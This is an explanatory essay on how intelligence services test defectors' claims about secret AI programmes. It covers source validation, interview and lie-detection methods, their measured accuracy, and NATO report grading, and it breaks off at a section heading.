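# Verifying defectors' claims about secret AI programmes

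## Defectors' reports and why a secret AI programme is hard to confirm

Human intelligence (HUMINT) is information that a government obtains from people rather than from intercepted messages, satellite images or published material. Some of it comes from defectors, people who leave a state or its service and offer what they know to another state. Defectors have long given accounts of secret weapons programmes, some accurate and some invented. A defector could likewise claim that a state is secretly funding or building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The intelligence service that hears the claim must decide how far to believe it, often with one source and little time.

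### The "AGI Manhattan Project" of 2017

In the summer of 2017, Sam Altman, a founder of the AI company OpenAI and now its chief executive, told US intelligence officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China, according to an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any cognitive task a person can; the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.) He said that OpenAI would fall behind without billions of dollars in public money. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings, and after one of them he promised an official evidence that never came. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation on 6 April, and *OpenAI #16*, by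 the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage about these meetings.

An official who looked into the claim found no evidence of such a project. "It was just being used as a sales pitch," the official told The New Yorker, as quoted by Kanchwala (2026) in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. Some retellings go further. Landymore writes in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that the official concluded Altman made it all up, and thezvi calls the claim false however Altman worded it. A search that found nothing doesn't by itself support either conclusion. How strong that evidence is depends on where the official looked and what a real programme would have left there to find.

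Altman told the magazine that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way", which disputes the wording but leaves open whether he said something similar. He later published a long statement calling the profile "incendiary". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* covers that statement at length but does not mention China.

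Altman was a company executive talking to his own government, not a defector, and he did not claim to have worked inside a Chinese programme. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz traces the comparison to a May 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that AI needed a Manhattan Project; the rival in the story could be China or Google, depending on the setting. That history makes the "sales pitch" reading more plausible, but it is not evidence about what China was doing. The officials still faced much the same problem as they would have with a defector, because they had an alarming claim from someone who stood to gain from it and no evidence they could check.

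### From first contact to briefing

Suppose an engineer at a government computing institute visits a foreign embassy while at a conference abroad and offers an account of a hidden AI programme. The engineer is a walk-in, a person who approaches an intelligence service unasked. Some walk-ins defect, but others go home and keep reporting in secret, and some defectors leave only after a service has courted them for years.

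Embassies see many walk-ins. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, writes that many of the most valuable agents began this way, but that most walk-ins are deranged, inventing their stories, planted by a hostile service or otherwise unhelpful. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who worked for the CIA from 2008 to 2014, adds that embassy staff typically can't tell which kind has arrived, and that the risk of turning away an important source is too great. Someone therefore has to interview an engineer who walks in with claims about a secret AI programme.

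A defecting engineer's account goes first to a case officer, the intelligence officer who recruits, meets and questions sources. Case officers know how to handle people but may know very little about machine learning. Mulligan doubts that many would recognise the significance of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, if a source mentioned it. He proposes basic AI training for every case officer, with headquarters supplying deeper expertise. Until that happens, the person taking notes may not know which details matter. An untrained officer might never ask whether a cluster of chips was training a new model or only running an old one, though the answer could decide the whole question.

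Source validation should come next, which means checking the source's identity, access, motive, record and possible control by others. Meanwhile, the case officer turns the notes into a written report, normally replacing the engineer's name with a short description of the source. Analysts, who will probably never meet the engineer, compare the report with intercepts, imagery and published research to look for corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not depend on the original source. Their assessment, which may reduce several hours of halting conversation to two sentences, then goes to a decision-maker such as a minister or president, who can respond with export controls, new spending or diplomacy, or choose not to act.

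Analysts are even further removed from the engineer if the engineer went to a different country's embassy. A partner service, meaning a foreign intelligence service that shares reports, may pass on the text without giving access to the source. The reports of Curveball, the Iraqi who described mobile weapons laboratories that did not exist, reached American analysts this way, through German intelligence.

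Intelligence about AI may reach companies as well as governments. Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, relays a Washington Post report of December 2026 that a new CIA unit now briefs American AI firms on where Chinese AI is advancing or struggling. The Post cited one current and two former officials, and could not confirm which firms take part. If the report is right, the briefings make circular reporting possible, in which one original claim returns by several paths and looks like several sources. For example, an executive who heard a defector's story in a briefing could sincerely repeat it to another part of government as something the industry knows.

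### Four ways a report can be false

A defector may be sincere but wrong. Such mistakes are easy to make in a secret programme because most staff see only part of it. A technician who has installed thousands of AI chips in a guarded building may infer that the state is training a powerful model there, when the building actually runs ordinary cloud services for a ministry. Testing the technician's sincerity would not reveal the mistake, but it helps to separate what the technician saw from what they concluded.

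With hearsay, the mistake may come from someone other than the source, who may be faithfully repeating what another person said. "I've heard things" is about as clear an example as the public record holds. Details also get distorted as they are passed on. Defense Mirror's *Chinese Scientist Defects to U.S. Carrying Hypersonic Weapons Secrets* repeats a British newspaper's account, from unnamed sources, of a scientist who had worked on a glide vehicle "capable of carrying DF-17 missiles". In fact, the DF-17 is the missile, and it carries the glide vehicle. The error may not have been the scientist's, and it does not disprove the story, but somebody in the chain did not understand what they were passing on.

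A source may also be a fabricator, someone who invents or embellishes information for personal reasons. Mulligan's examples of these reasons include wanting more pay, fearing that the service will end the relationship, and losing access to real secrets. A good record doesn't rule out fabrication, because an agent who reported truthfully for years may start inventing after losing access. Mulligan also thinks that language models make fabrication easier. A fabricator can give a model names, organisation charts and old reports and get back plausible new ones, and can now forge supporting photographs and documents, which used to require an intelligence agency's help. He suggests that agents may already be doing this, but cites nobody who has been caught. An AI programme looks especially easy to invent this way because the field publishes so much of its vocabulary and methods, so fluent technical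 talk is weak evidence that a source ever worked in a secret laboratory.

Finally, a foreign service may be directing the source. A controlled source is secretly run by the service they appear to betray, and may be a double agent or a planted volunteer, known as a dangle. Mulligan lists "doubling" among the reasons agents fabricate. But a lone fabricator can use only what they can find or forge, while a service can give its agent true secrets to build trust and arrange for other evidence to match the story. The service might want a rival to waste money on a race or watch the wrong site.

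A defector's report can be wrong for more than one reason. The same engineer can describe a building accurately, misjudge what it is for, and embellish a minister's visit to improve the odds of asylum.

### Five claims inside one

The claim "They have a secret AI programme" contains at least five narrower claims, and each can be true while the next is false. One is about compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI systems.

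| Claim | What the defector asserts | Who would know at first hand | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The state is paying for AI work through hidden channels | A finance official or contractor | Whether the money bought anything useful |
| Compute | A site holds a large stock of AI chips | A data-centre engineer | What runs on the chips |
| Staff | Leading researchers have moved to undisclosed work | Colleagues and recruiters | What the researchers are working on |
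| Purpose | Leaders want a particular system, such as a weapon or AGI | Senior officials and project heads | Whether anyone can build it |
| Capability | A system can already do some specified thing | The people who tested it | Whether it works outside the test |

Few people would have first-hand knowledge of all five. If a data-centre engineer is as precise about the leadership's intentions as about the chips, part of the account is probably hearsay or fabrication.

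Splitting the claim also guards against the common error of overestimating the chance that the whole story is true. In an invented example, an analyst puts the money claim at 90 per cent, the compute claim at 80 per cent, the staff claim at 90 per cent, the purpose claim at 50 per cent and the capability claim at 30 per cent, each on the assumption that the claims before it are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or just under 10 per cent. A listener who hears the three likely claims first may well carry that confidence over to the last two.

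In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the state's backing and ambition were public. Altman's claim that year of a crash project aimed at AGI was much stronger. It was mostly about the project's purpose, and he offered no evidence for it.

Staff is the component of a secret programme that people most easily read too much into. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that people will matter far more than chips in a race for AGI, citing the hundreds of German scientists whom the Soviet Union took to a secret institute near Sukhumi, in Georgia, to work on its nuclear programme. *Brain Scanning* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2025) treats the emigration of American scientists as something to watch for signs of China's dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. Both are reasonable places to look, but an AI researcher who stops publishing may have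 joined a weapons project, a trading firm or a start-up that restricts publication, whereas a nuclear physicist who vanished to Sukhumi in the late 1940s had few likely employers.

### Why AI is harder to confirm than a weapons plant

The equipment is also ambiguous. Centrifuges enriching uranium have few possible uses, and international inspectors know them. A hall of AI chips could be training a military planning system or answering customers' questions about their phone bills, and the chips, cooling and power supply would look much alike. Its use could also change from one day to the next. Much of the work is software, which its owners can copy, move to another site or delete. No treaty obliges a state to declare a training run.

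AI programmes leave physical and financial traces, such as electricity demand and chip purchases, but these are mainly evidence about money and compute. Evidence of a programme's purpose is in meetings and documents, and human sources are most useful for reaching it. Mulligan lists leaders' intentions and the contents of computers cut off from any network among the things that only human sources may be able to reach. He is a former case officer arguing for the value of his old trade, but on this point it is hard to see what would replace human sources. A service therefore most needs the defector for the part of the story that it can least easily check by other means.

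A defector could conceivably bring out a copy of the programme's model, unlike a centrifuge hall, and analysts could then run it to see what it does. This would be strong evidence of the model's capability but weaker evidence of its origin, since a fabricator could adjust a freely available model and present it as the secret one.

No defector is publicly known to have exposed a secret AI programme. The closest public case is probably the scientist in Defense Mirror's account, who reportedly approached a British intelligence contact in Hong Kong in September 2021 and offered details of the glide vehicle in exchange for asylum for himself, his wife and their child. That case concerns a missile, and it rests on anonymous sources in one newspaper. The lack of public AI cases is weak evidence that no such defector exists, because an intelligence service with a good source inside a foreign AI programme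 would have every reason to keep the source secret.

The evidence on how reliable such reports are therefore has to come from nuclear, biological, chemical and missile programmes. In a number of those cases, inspectors, soldiers or official inquiries later established what had been there, so a defector's account can be compared with the truth. The sample is skewed towards famous successes and disasters. Its lessons about why sources lie, how hearsay comes to be treated as fact, and what gets lost between the interview and the briefing should apply to AI with little change. Its lessons about confirmation apply less well, because the weapons cases often ended with somebody finding, or failing to find, an object that had no innocent use.

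## Testing the source: identity, access, motive and truthfulness

A service that can interview the engineer can start checking their account before it has any independent evidence about the AI programme. It can confirm who the engineer is, work out what someone in that job could have seen, separate what the engineer saw from what they heard from colleagues, ask what the engineer wants, and ask questions whose answers it already knows. Following this order saves time, since there is little point in studying the motives of someone who never worked at the institute.

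### Identity and career

Identity checks start with the defector's passport, degree certificates, payslips, supervisors' names and the dates of every job. The case officer goes through the whole career from the beginning, looking for gaps and overlaps. In *The Interrogation of Defectors* (1960), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, Farndon, an interrogator of East European defectors, describes the procedure. The defector arrived at a safehouse by night and spent most of the first day on fingerprints, a medical examination, an IQ test and a questionnaire about his life and escape. That evening the interrogator gave him an informal dinner, let him talk about whatever he liked, and recorded the conversation so that staff could compare it with what he said in the formal sessions. According to Farndon, even planted agents gave away clues over dinner.

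Comparing two accounts by the same person needs no knowledge of machine learning, so the method should work as well on an AI engineer as on a Soviet radar operator. AI researchers also tend to leave a public record of theses, conference papers, shared code and workshop photographs before they stop publishing, but an impostor can study it too. Someone could claim the career of a real engineer who stopped publishing three years ago and learn the names of that engineer's colleagues from the papers. A former classmate now living abroad might be able to confirm or reject the claimed identity from one photograph, but everyone the service asks learns that the engineer has defected.

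Confirming a defector's identity does not rule out a planted source, because a foreign intelligence service can send an engineer who really worked at the institute and whose documents are all genuine.

### What the source could have seen

A job title is weak evidence of access. Mulligan points out that many people work for a ministry or similar body, hold a title such as programme manager that plausibly brings access, and would like a second income. The case officer therefore tries to reconstruct the engineer's ordinary working week, asking which building the engineer entered and with what badge, which computer accounts the engineer held and who approved them, and who was in the Monday meeting.

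Much of the access to an AI programme is digital, so habits from weapons debriefing may mislead. A source who could draw the floor plan of a centrifuge hall had shown something important. But an AI engineer may have read every training log without ever entering the hall where the chips are, while a maintenance worker who walked through it daily saw only cabinets and cables. A service that judges access by the floor plan would wrongly favour the maintenance worker.

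After establishing what the engineer could have seen, the officer needs to follow up each statement with "How do you know that?" The US Army's manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006) has separate passages on hearsay and on questioning a source alongside a technical expert. An AI debriefing needs both, because the expert can ask whether the engineer saw the chips running a training job or inferred it from the electricity bill.

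Hearsay loses accuracy at every step. In *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of how intelligence services treat testimony, Tucker suggests multiplying the reliability of each link in the chain. If a source passes on 90 per cent of what they hear intact, and heard it from someone who is only 50 per cent reliable, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So if an engineer faithfully repeats a boss's account of a minister's orders, but the boss only half remembered them from a banquet speech, the engineer's care doesn't make the account any more reliable. The calculation also covers only what is lost in retelling, not the possibility that the minister may have been boasting.

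### Competence and credibility: an accountant and an engineer

In a 2007 article on human sources of intelligence, Schum and Morris divided a source's trustworthiness into competence and credibility. Competence consists of access (whether the source was in a position to observe what they report) and understanding (whether they could make sense of it). Credibility has three parts. Veracity is whether the source believes what they are saying. Objectivity is whether that belief came from what they observed, or from what they expected or wanted to observe. Observational sensitivity is how good the observation was, given the source's senses and the conditions at the time.

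Tecuci and colleagues (2016) extend this scheme in *Assessing the Believability of Evidence* and describe a basic error in intelligence analysis, treating a source's competence as evidence of credibility. The two are separate, because a source may understand a subject and lie about it, or report honestly on something they don't understand.

Suppose that an accountant and an engineer both defect from the same hidden AI project.

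| | The accountant | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Budgets, invoices and payroll | Machines, job queues and error logs |
| Understanding | Recognises a shell company, but not a training run | Recognises a training run, but not a shell company |
| Veracity | Might inflate the sums to earn a larger fee | Might inflate the danger to get a hearing |
| Objectivity | May see concealment in any odd payment | May assume that any large model is for the army |
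| Quality of observation | Worked on the ledgers for three years | Saw the main cluster twice, on night shifts |

The accountant is the better source on the money and perhaps, through the invoices, on the number of chips, while the engineer is the better source on what the chips were doing. Neither is a good source on what the leadership wants, and if both say confidently that the state is building AGI, they may be repeating the same workplace rumour. The service needs to judge each claim separately, because a single grade for each person would hide these differences.

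Tucker objects to including understanding at all, because a source can pass on a message without understanding it. In his example, a mole sends true secrets to the other side through a colleague who thinks he is delivering disinformation. The objection holds for the accountant's invoices, which are equally informative whether or not the accountant knows what an accelerator chip is. It is much weaker for the engineer's statement that the new model "can plan military operations". That statement is an interpretation, and its value depends on whether the engineer watched a serious test or a demonstration for visiting generals.

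Splitting credibility into parts also changes how the service should respond to a doubt. If the doubt is about veracity, more interviews or an outside check on the source may help. If it is about objectivity, a lie detector won't reveal the problem, because the source may sincerely believe a wrong conclusion. The service should instead go back over what the engineer saw and have someone else draw the conclusion.

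### What the source wants

Case officers sort motives under money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise means coercion, usually through a secret the source needs to keep hidden. Defectors normally also want a safe place to live. Farndon expected them to ingratiate themselves with interrogators in the hope of better resettlement. He advised interrogators to use that dependence, noting that defectors soon learn they receive more favours when they cooperate more. This encourages defectors to talk, but it also teaches them that a richer story brings better housing, which mattered with Curveball, who wanted residency in Germany.

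Each motive tends to distort a story in a different way. A source who is paid per report has reason to spread one secret over several meetings. Someone acting from ego tends to exaggerate their own role, and someone under coercion may give as little as possible. None of these motives makes a claim false. An accountant who sells ledgers out of greed may still be selling real ones, and an intelligence service would recruit almost nobody if it accepted only sources with pure motives.

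People who work on AI may defect because they fear what it could do, a motive that the weapons cases illustrate poorly. Mulligan writes that many potential sources are conflicted about their work because of the dangers AI may pose. Some will respond to the usual appeal to help the West win. Others will see rivalry between states as trivial beside a threat to humanity's survival, and will want to hear that only the United States can develop AI with care. Mulligan offers this as advice on recruitment, but it also matters for validation. An engineer who has defected to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to make it sound close, and may do so sincerely. Of the five components in the table, objectivity suffers most, and a case officer looking for greed could miss the bias.

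A service can weaken some of these incentives. It could settle the engineer's asylum after confirming identity and access but before starting detailed questioning, so that the story about the minister brings the engineer no further benefit. The service would then lose some of the leverage that Farndon valued.

### Questions whose answers the service knows

The most useful test of an account is to compare it with facts that a real insider would know and an outsider could not look up. The service asks about these facts without showing that it already knows them. Fluent technical talk proves little in AI, so better questions concern the week when the cooling failed, the name of the internal software that assigns chips to jobs, or the team that lost its share of chips in the spring. Some questions should cover matters outside the source's job. An accountant who can recite the model's training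 settings either got them from someone else's work or made them up.

Farndon warned that leading questions prompt a defector to give the answer that seems wanted, and so produce a good deal of fabrication. Many people who are tired, frightened and hoping for a visa will say yes if asked "Was the army involved?" Asking "Who came to the building?" gives them less indication of which answer the interviewer wants.

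These tests are much harder to apply to AI programmes. A service collects private facts from earlier sources, intercepts and captured documents, and it may have decades of them on a long-running missile programme but none on a new AI programme. The first defector from a secret laboratory is therefore the hardest to test, even though that defector's report matters most.

When the service does have a relevant fact, it should withhold it for as long as possible, because a liar who doesn't know about it may contradict it instead of building a story around it. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, 82 Swedish police trainees each interviewed one mock suspect, who was either guilty or innocent of a staged theft. Half of the trainees had learned to ask for a full account first, then ask questions that covered the evidence without revealing it, and disclose it only at the end. They judged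 85.4 per cent of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent for the other trainees, who had the same evidence but no training in using it.

That is a large difference, but it comes from a fairly small experiment in which the suspects had little at stake and the evidence was certain because the experimenters had arranged it. An intelligence service's "known fact" may be a guess from a satellite photograph, and if the engineer contradicts it, the engineer may be right. The service may also prefer never to disclose the fact. A police officer can reveal the evidence at the end of an interview, but if a case officer does this with a planted source, a hostile service learns what the case officer's service knows.

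Other interview methods try to make remembered accounts easier to tell from invented ones. In *Noncoercive Human Intelligence Gathering*, Dando and Ormerod (2019) describe the modified cognitive interview, which asks a person to tell everything in detail, then go through it again by what they saw, heard and felt, and in chronological order, before adding or correcting anything. People who were there tend to give richer detail, while liars give shorter answers and make more mistakes. In the laboratory work that Dando and Ormerod summarise, the method exposed between 82 and 92 per cent of deceivers. That range does not show how many honest people the interviewers wrongly accused, which matters just as much to a service with a rare good source.

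In a different method, controlled cognitive engagement, the interviewer starts with friendly talk to learn how the person normally behaves, then gets them to commit to an account, then asks about things they ought to know if the account is true. In a trial at international airports, security staff using it reached up to 74 per cent accuracy when only one passenger in a thousand was a planted deceiver. The last stage would suit an AI engineer well, because anyone who has maintained a large cluster has opinions about what breaks.

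Dando and Ormerod's own experiment studied people who withhold information, as genuine defectors also do, often to protect friends. They staged an accident in front of 157 volunteers in which a researcher smashed a laptop and blamed a student, then gave the volunteers an incentive to conceal the student's part. Controlled cognitive engagement got some of the concealed information from 67 per cent of them, against 36 per cent for the modified cognitive interview. Adding a moral appeal stressing the volunteer's personal responsibility also helped (65 per cent with it and 39 per cent without). Both methods use patience rather than threats. However, a defector protecting a brother who still works at the institute may have a stronger reason to stay silent than these volunteers, who were protecting a stranger from a repair bill.

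### How well anyone can detect a lie

Many interrogators believe they can spot a liar by sight. Farndon recommended a one-way mirror behind the desk. He described agents who acted like wronged innocents, then smiled slyly and preened when left alone. He also sorted defectors into four personality types and thought the "rational" type rarely turned out to be an agent, but he gave no figures.

Research suggests that unaided judgement is a poor way to detect lies. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis pooled experiments from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe people. Professionals did no better than anyone else. The 54 per cent figure is still the usual human baseline in later work,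 such as *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D to 3D Face Reconstruction* (Ngo, 2021).

Most of those experiments used short statements by strangers with little to lose, whereas a case officer may have weeks with a defector. That time helps mainly by allowing more checking. There is no good reason to think it makes the officer better at spotting lies by watching the defector.

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In 2003 a US National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence and concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident are much more accurate than chance but far from perfect when the people tested have not been trained to beat them. The committee was more sceptical about screening, where the examiner has no particular incident to ask about. It gave the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A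 test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. Relaxing the test until only 39 loyal employees failed would let 8 of the 10 spies pass.

An embassy faces the opposite mixture, since most walk-ins are useless or deceptive. Suppose that 20 out of 100 walk-ins are genuine and the other 80 are deceptive, and that a test is right about 80 per cent of each group. Sixteen genuine walk-ins pass, but so do 16 deceptive ones, so half of those who pass are deceptive. Failing is more informative, as 64 of the 68 who fail are deceptive, but the other four are genuine sources whom the service may have sent home.

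The CIA has turned away good sources on a large scale. *Impact of the "Monster Plot"*, a CIA review released in 2019, found that some officers' distrustful methods in the 1960s, the period of the Nosenko case, impeded the development of new sources and cast doubt on existing ones.

Newer technology has not made lie detection much more accurate. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, covers 25 years of computer programs that classify written or transcribed statements as true or false. Pooled accuracy across 3,653 models was 74.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4). Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical ones, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them without further training. Older methods, in which trained people score a statement by hand,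 reach about 70 per cent. In a meta-analysis cited in the review, interview methods that make lying more mentally demanding reached 71 per cent, against 56 for standard interviews. The 71 per cent figure is probably a better guide to the accuracy of cognitive interviewing than the 82 to 92 per cent from single laboratories.

Even the 74 per cent figure may overstate how well the programs would perform on defectors' statements. Only about 12 per cent of the research reports used statements whose truth anyone could verify. About 42 per cent concerned fake reviews, and 82 per cent used English text. Most studied outright fabrication, but real deception more often hides a false detail inside a true account. An engineer, for example, might describe a building correctly but invent a minister's visit, perhaps speaking in Mandarin through an interpreter. Loconte and colleagues note that cues to lying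 often don't carry over from one language to another.

The next table applies several of these accuracies to the same 100 imaginary walk-ins, 20 of them genuine. For each method, it uses a single accuracy for honest and deceptive people, although real methods are not equally accurate for both. The next part explains the result used in the row for video tests.

| Method | Accuracy | Genuine who pass | Deceptive who pass | Share of passes that are genuine |
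|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human judgement | 54% | 11 | 37 | 23% |
| Video classifier on unfamiliar footage | 59% | 12 | 33 | 26% |
| Mentally demanding interview | 71% | 14 | 23 | 38% |
| Automated analysis of statements | 74% | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| The invented test above | 80% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Best laboratory video result | 98% | 20 | 2 | 92% |

Before any test, 20 per cent of the walk-ins were genuine. Among those who pass an officer's judgement of their demeanour, the figure is 23 per cent, though the officer probably feels much surer than that. Combining methods can help. If two tests are each 80 per cent accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, about 13 genuine and 3 deceptive people out of 100 would pass both. But if both tests depend on nervousness, their mistakes are related, and a calm liar would pass both. A face-reading test and a check of the payroll records are much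 less likely to be wrong about the same people.

### The 98 per cent lie detector

A test that was 98 per cent accurate would change the table completely. Mulligan cites such a result as evidence that AI could help with validation, but warns that performance in the field would doubtless be less impressive. The result comes from Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods*. They used software to extract facial muscle movements, gaze, head position and micro-expressions (very brief involuntary facial movements) from video. They then trained a classifier on the measurements that best separated liars from truth-tellers. The classifier was 98.07 per cent accurate on a set of "real-life" videos and 98.23 per cent accurate on a set called MU3D.

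Only one of the two datasets, MU3D, is a laboratory collection, though Mulligan describes the setting as a laboratory one. The other is evidently Real Life Trials, a widely used set of clips from public court hearings. Both are small. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, count 121 clips in the court set, of which they could use 108, showing 58 people. MU3D has 320 clips of 80 people, each telling two truths and two lies.

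When Guo and colleagues trained and tested their own systems within each collection, the best scores were about 76 per cent on the court clips and 58 per cent on MU3D. A jump from 58 to 98 on the same videos might reflect a much better method, or a leak between training and testing, which is easy to cause by accident in sets this small. In the court clips, a program trained on a clip of a defendant lying can label that defendant's other clip by recognising the face. This would not work on MU3D, where everyone both lies and tells the truth, but choosing the best measurements with the test clips included would inflate the score there too. It is unclear whether either happened in this case. The labels on the court clips may also be wrong, because researchers generally have to infer who was lying from the outcome of the case, and courts make mistakes.

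The more important test is on people and settings that were not in the training data, since no service will have training videos of its next walk-in. Guo and colleagues trained systems on one collection and tested them on another, and the best average accuracy was 58.58 per cent. *DecepGPT* (2026), a newer system, reached 87.82 per cent on the court clips, but between 57 and 63 per cent on collections it had not trained on. *SVC 2025* (2025), a paper by the organisers of a research competition on the problem, calls performance across collections "unsatisfactory". These results are the main reason to expect the 98 per cent to fall in an embassy, and they suggest that it could fall most of the way to chance.

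Eye tracking has done a little better on a much easier task. In *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception*, Foucher, de Leon-Martinez and Moro (2025) had 87 people reveal, conceal or fake the value of a playing card at a computer, and 36 others do something similar in front of an experimenter. Their best program was right 74 per cent of the time when it had to choose between two answers. Concealing a card is quite different from concealing an employer, and a defector who fears for family at home may look agitated while telling the truth.

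### Drones, and an AI officer at the front desk

Mulligan's other proposals depend less on reading faces. He suggests that AI-controlled drones could watch agents cheaply to check their claims about where they work, whom they meet and how they live. This is his strongest idea about validation, because it produces facts about identity and access that do not depend on anyone's impression of sincerity. But it can only help with a source who is still in place, and the engineer who has already defected no longer goes to the institute. Even with a source in place, a small drone loitering near a guarded AI site could alert the people the source is hiding from. Mulligan lists plausible deniability as an advantage, but it protects only the intelligence service.

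He also proposes that an "AI officer" should handle the first contact with walk-ins, to spare case officers from meeting dangerous people. He writes that current technology can help to identify problematic walk-ins, whom ordinary embassy staff could then safely turn away, and that better systems might one day recognise planted sources. He cites no trial of such a system. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his own observation that the risk of turning away an important source is too great, because any automatic filter with the accuracies in the table would reject some genuine walk-ins. At 80 per cent accuracy, it would reject four of the 20, possibly including the engineer.

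A more modest version looks better. An AI system could talk to the engineer in their own language, know enough about machine learning to ask good follow-up questions, and keep an exact record for later comparison, much as Farndon's interrogators recorded the first dinner. It would then pass everyone on to a person, with the urgent cases first. This would partly solve the problem of case officers who cannot tell which technical details matter. Mulligan himself suggests, as a minimum, a similar system to help officers weigh the risks of a face-to-face meeting.

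Even then, the officer would have to decide how much weight to give the machine's result, and people do this badly. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate lie-detection model perform worse, and others in which people trusted an algorithm too much. A hostile service could also rehearse its planted source against similar software as often as it liked. A genuine engineer may know better than anyone else there how a recorded conversation with a computer can leak, and may leave before a person arrives.

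## Grading a report and working out how much it should change a judgement

Once the case officer has questioned the engineer, the report needs a grade before it goes to analysts who will never meet either of them. Many armed forces and intelligence services use a scale that British naval intelligence devised in the Second World War and NATO later adopted. It uses a letter to grade the source and a number to grade the information, so a report might be marked B2 or C3. The grade indicates roughly how good the report is, but not how far it should change an analyst's existing judgement. Analysts can work that out with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

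### A letter for the source and a number for the claim

Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces the definitions from NATO's 2003 standard. Later doctrine has reworded some of them (grade 1 became "completely credible") but kept the scheme.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
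| B | Usually reliable: right in the past, with some doubt in this case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports support it, but may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, with some basis for confidence | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but fits the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
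| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports |
| F | Cannot be judged: not used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The engineer has never reported before, so the letter grade for the source's reliability is F, however good the passport and payslips are. The number, which grades the claim itself, depends on what else the service knows. A new claim about an old missile programme might get a 3 or a 4, because analysts have years of reports to compare it with. If the service knows nothing about the state's hidden AI work, the engineer's claim gets a 6. Analysts would then receive the first report from inside a secret laboratory with a grade of F6, which gives them almost no help in deciding whether to believe it.

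F is also easy to misread, since it comes after E in the list. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a version of the letter scale with a note that F means the source has no reporting history, not necessarily that the source shouldn't be trusted. That version also combines authenticity, trustworthiness and competence into a single letter, which would hide how much better the accountant is on money than on machine learning.

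NATO's rule allows a grade of 1 only when the officer is certain that the new information comes from a different source than the information already on file. If nobody can guarantee that, the best available grade is 2, however many reports agree.

Under the standard, officers should also judge the letter and the number independently, because a trusted source can pass on an improbable rumour (A5) and a known liar can say something that others have confirmed (E1).

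### How officers use the grades

Officers mostly don't keep the two ratings separate. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) gave 37 US Army captains a set of written tasks, then repeated most of them two weeks later. All 37 had nearly finished an intelligence course, and 21 had used the scale on the job. Samet had excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so the results probably make the scale look better than it is.

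In one task, a computer fault had wiped out half of the grade, and the captains had to estimate the missing half from the half that remained. Ten of them treated the letter and the number as unrelated, as the army's manual implied they should. The other 27 expected the two to match, A with 1, B with 2 and so on. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not make the two judgements independently. In an earlier army field exercise that Samet describes, matching pairs made up 87 per cent of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74 per cent.

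It is hard to blame the 27 because, as Samet points out, when an officer knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the sender's record is the best estimate of its accuracy. But if the number usually just matches the letter, it adds little, and an analyst who sees B2 can't tell whether anyone checked the claim itself.

When the two ratings disagreed, the captains gave more weight to the number. In another task they were given two reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, and chose the more likely one. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. They chose the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. When they put probabilities on the combined grades, a drop of two steps on the letter scale lowered the probability about as much as a drop of one step on the number scale.

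The captains largely agreed on how the grades ranked but not on what probability each one implied. Their estimates of the chance that a report was true ranged from 40 to 80 per cent for "fairly reliable" (C), and over the same range for "possibly true". So one officer could grade a report C to mean that it was probably wrong, and another could read that C as a four-in-five chance that it was true.

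Samet wanted to replace both scales with a single number for the likelihood that the report is true, while keeping a separate record of each source's reliability, perhaps broken down by subject. Irwin and Mandel (2019) later argued in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* that the standard methods mask subjectivity instead of guiding it, and proposed flexible guidelines that take account of context. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) keeps two dimensions but treats credibility as the main one and updates it using the source's reliability.

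Samet's experiment is half a century old and concerned attacks on camps, but its results don't depend on the subject of the reports, so there is little reason to expect better agreement on AI. Agreement could well be worse, because an officer who can't follow the technical content has even less to go on besides the source's record.

### From 5 per cent to 24

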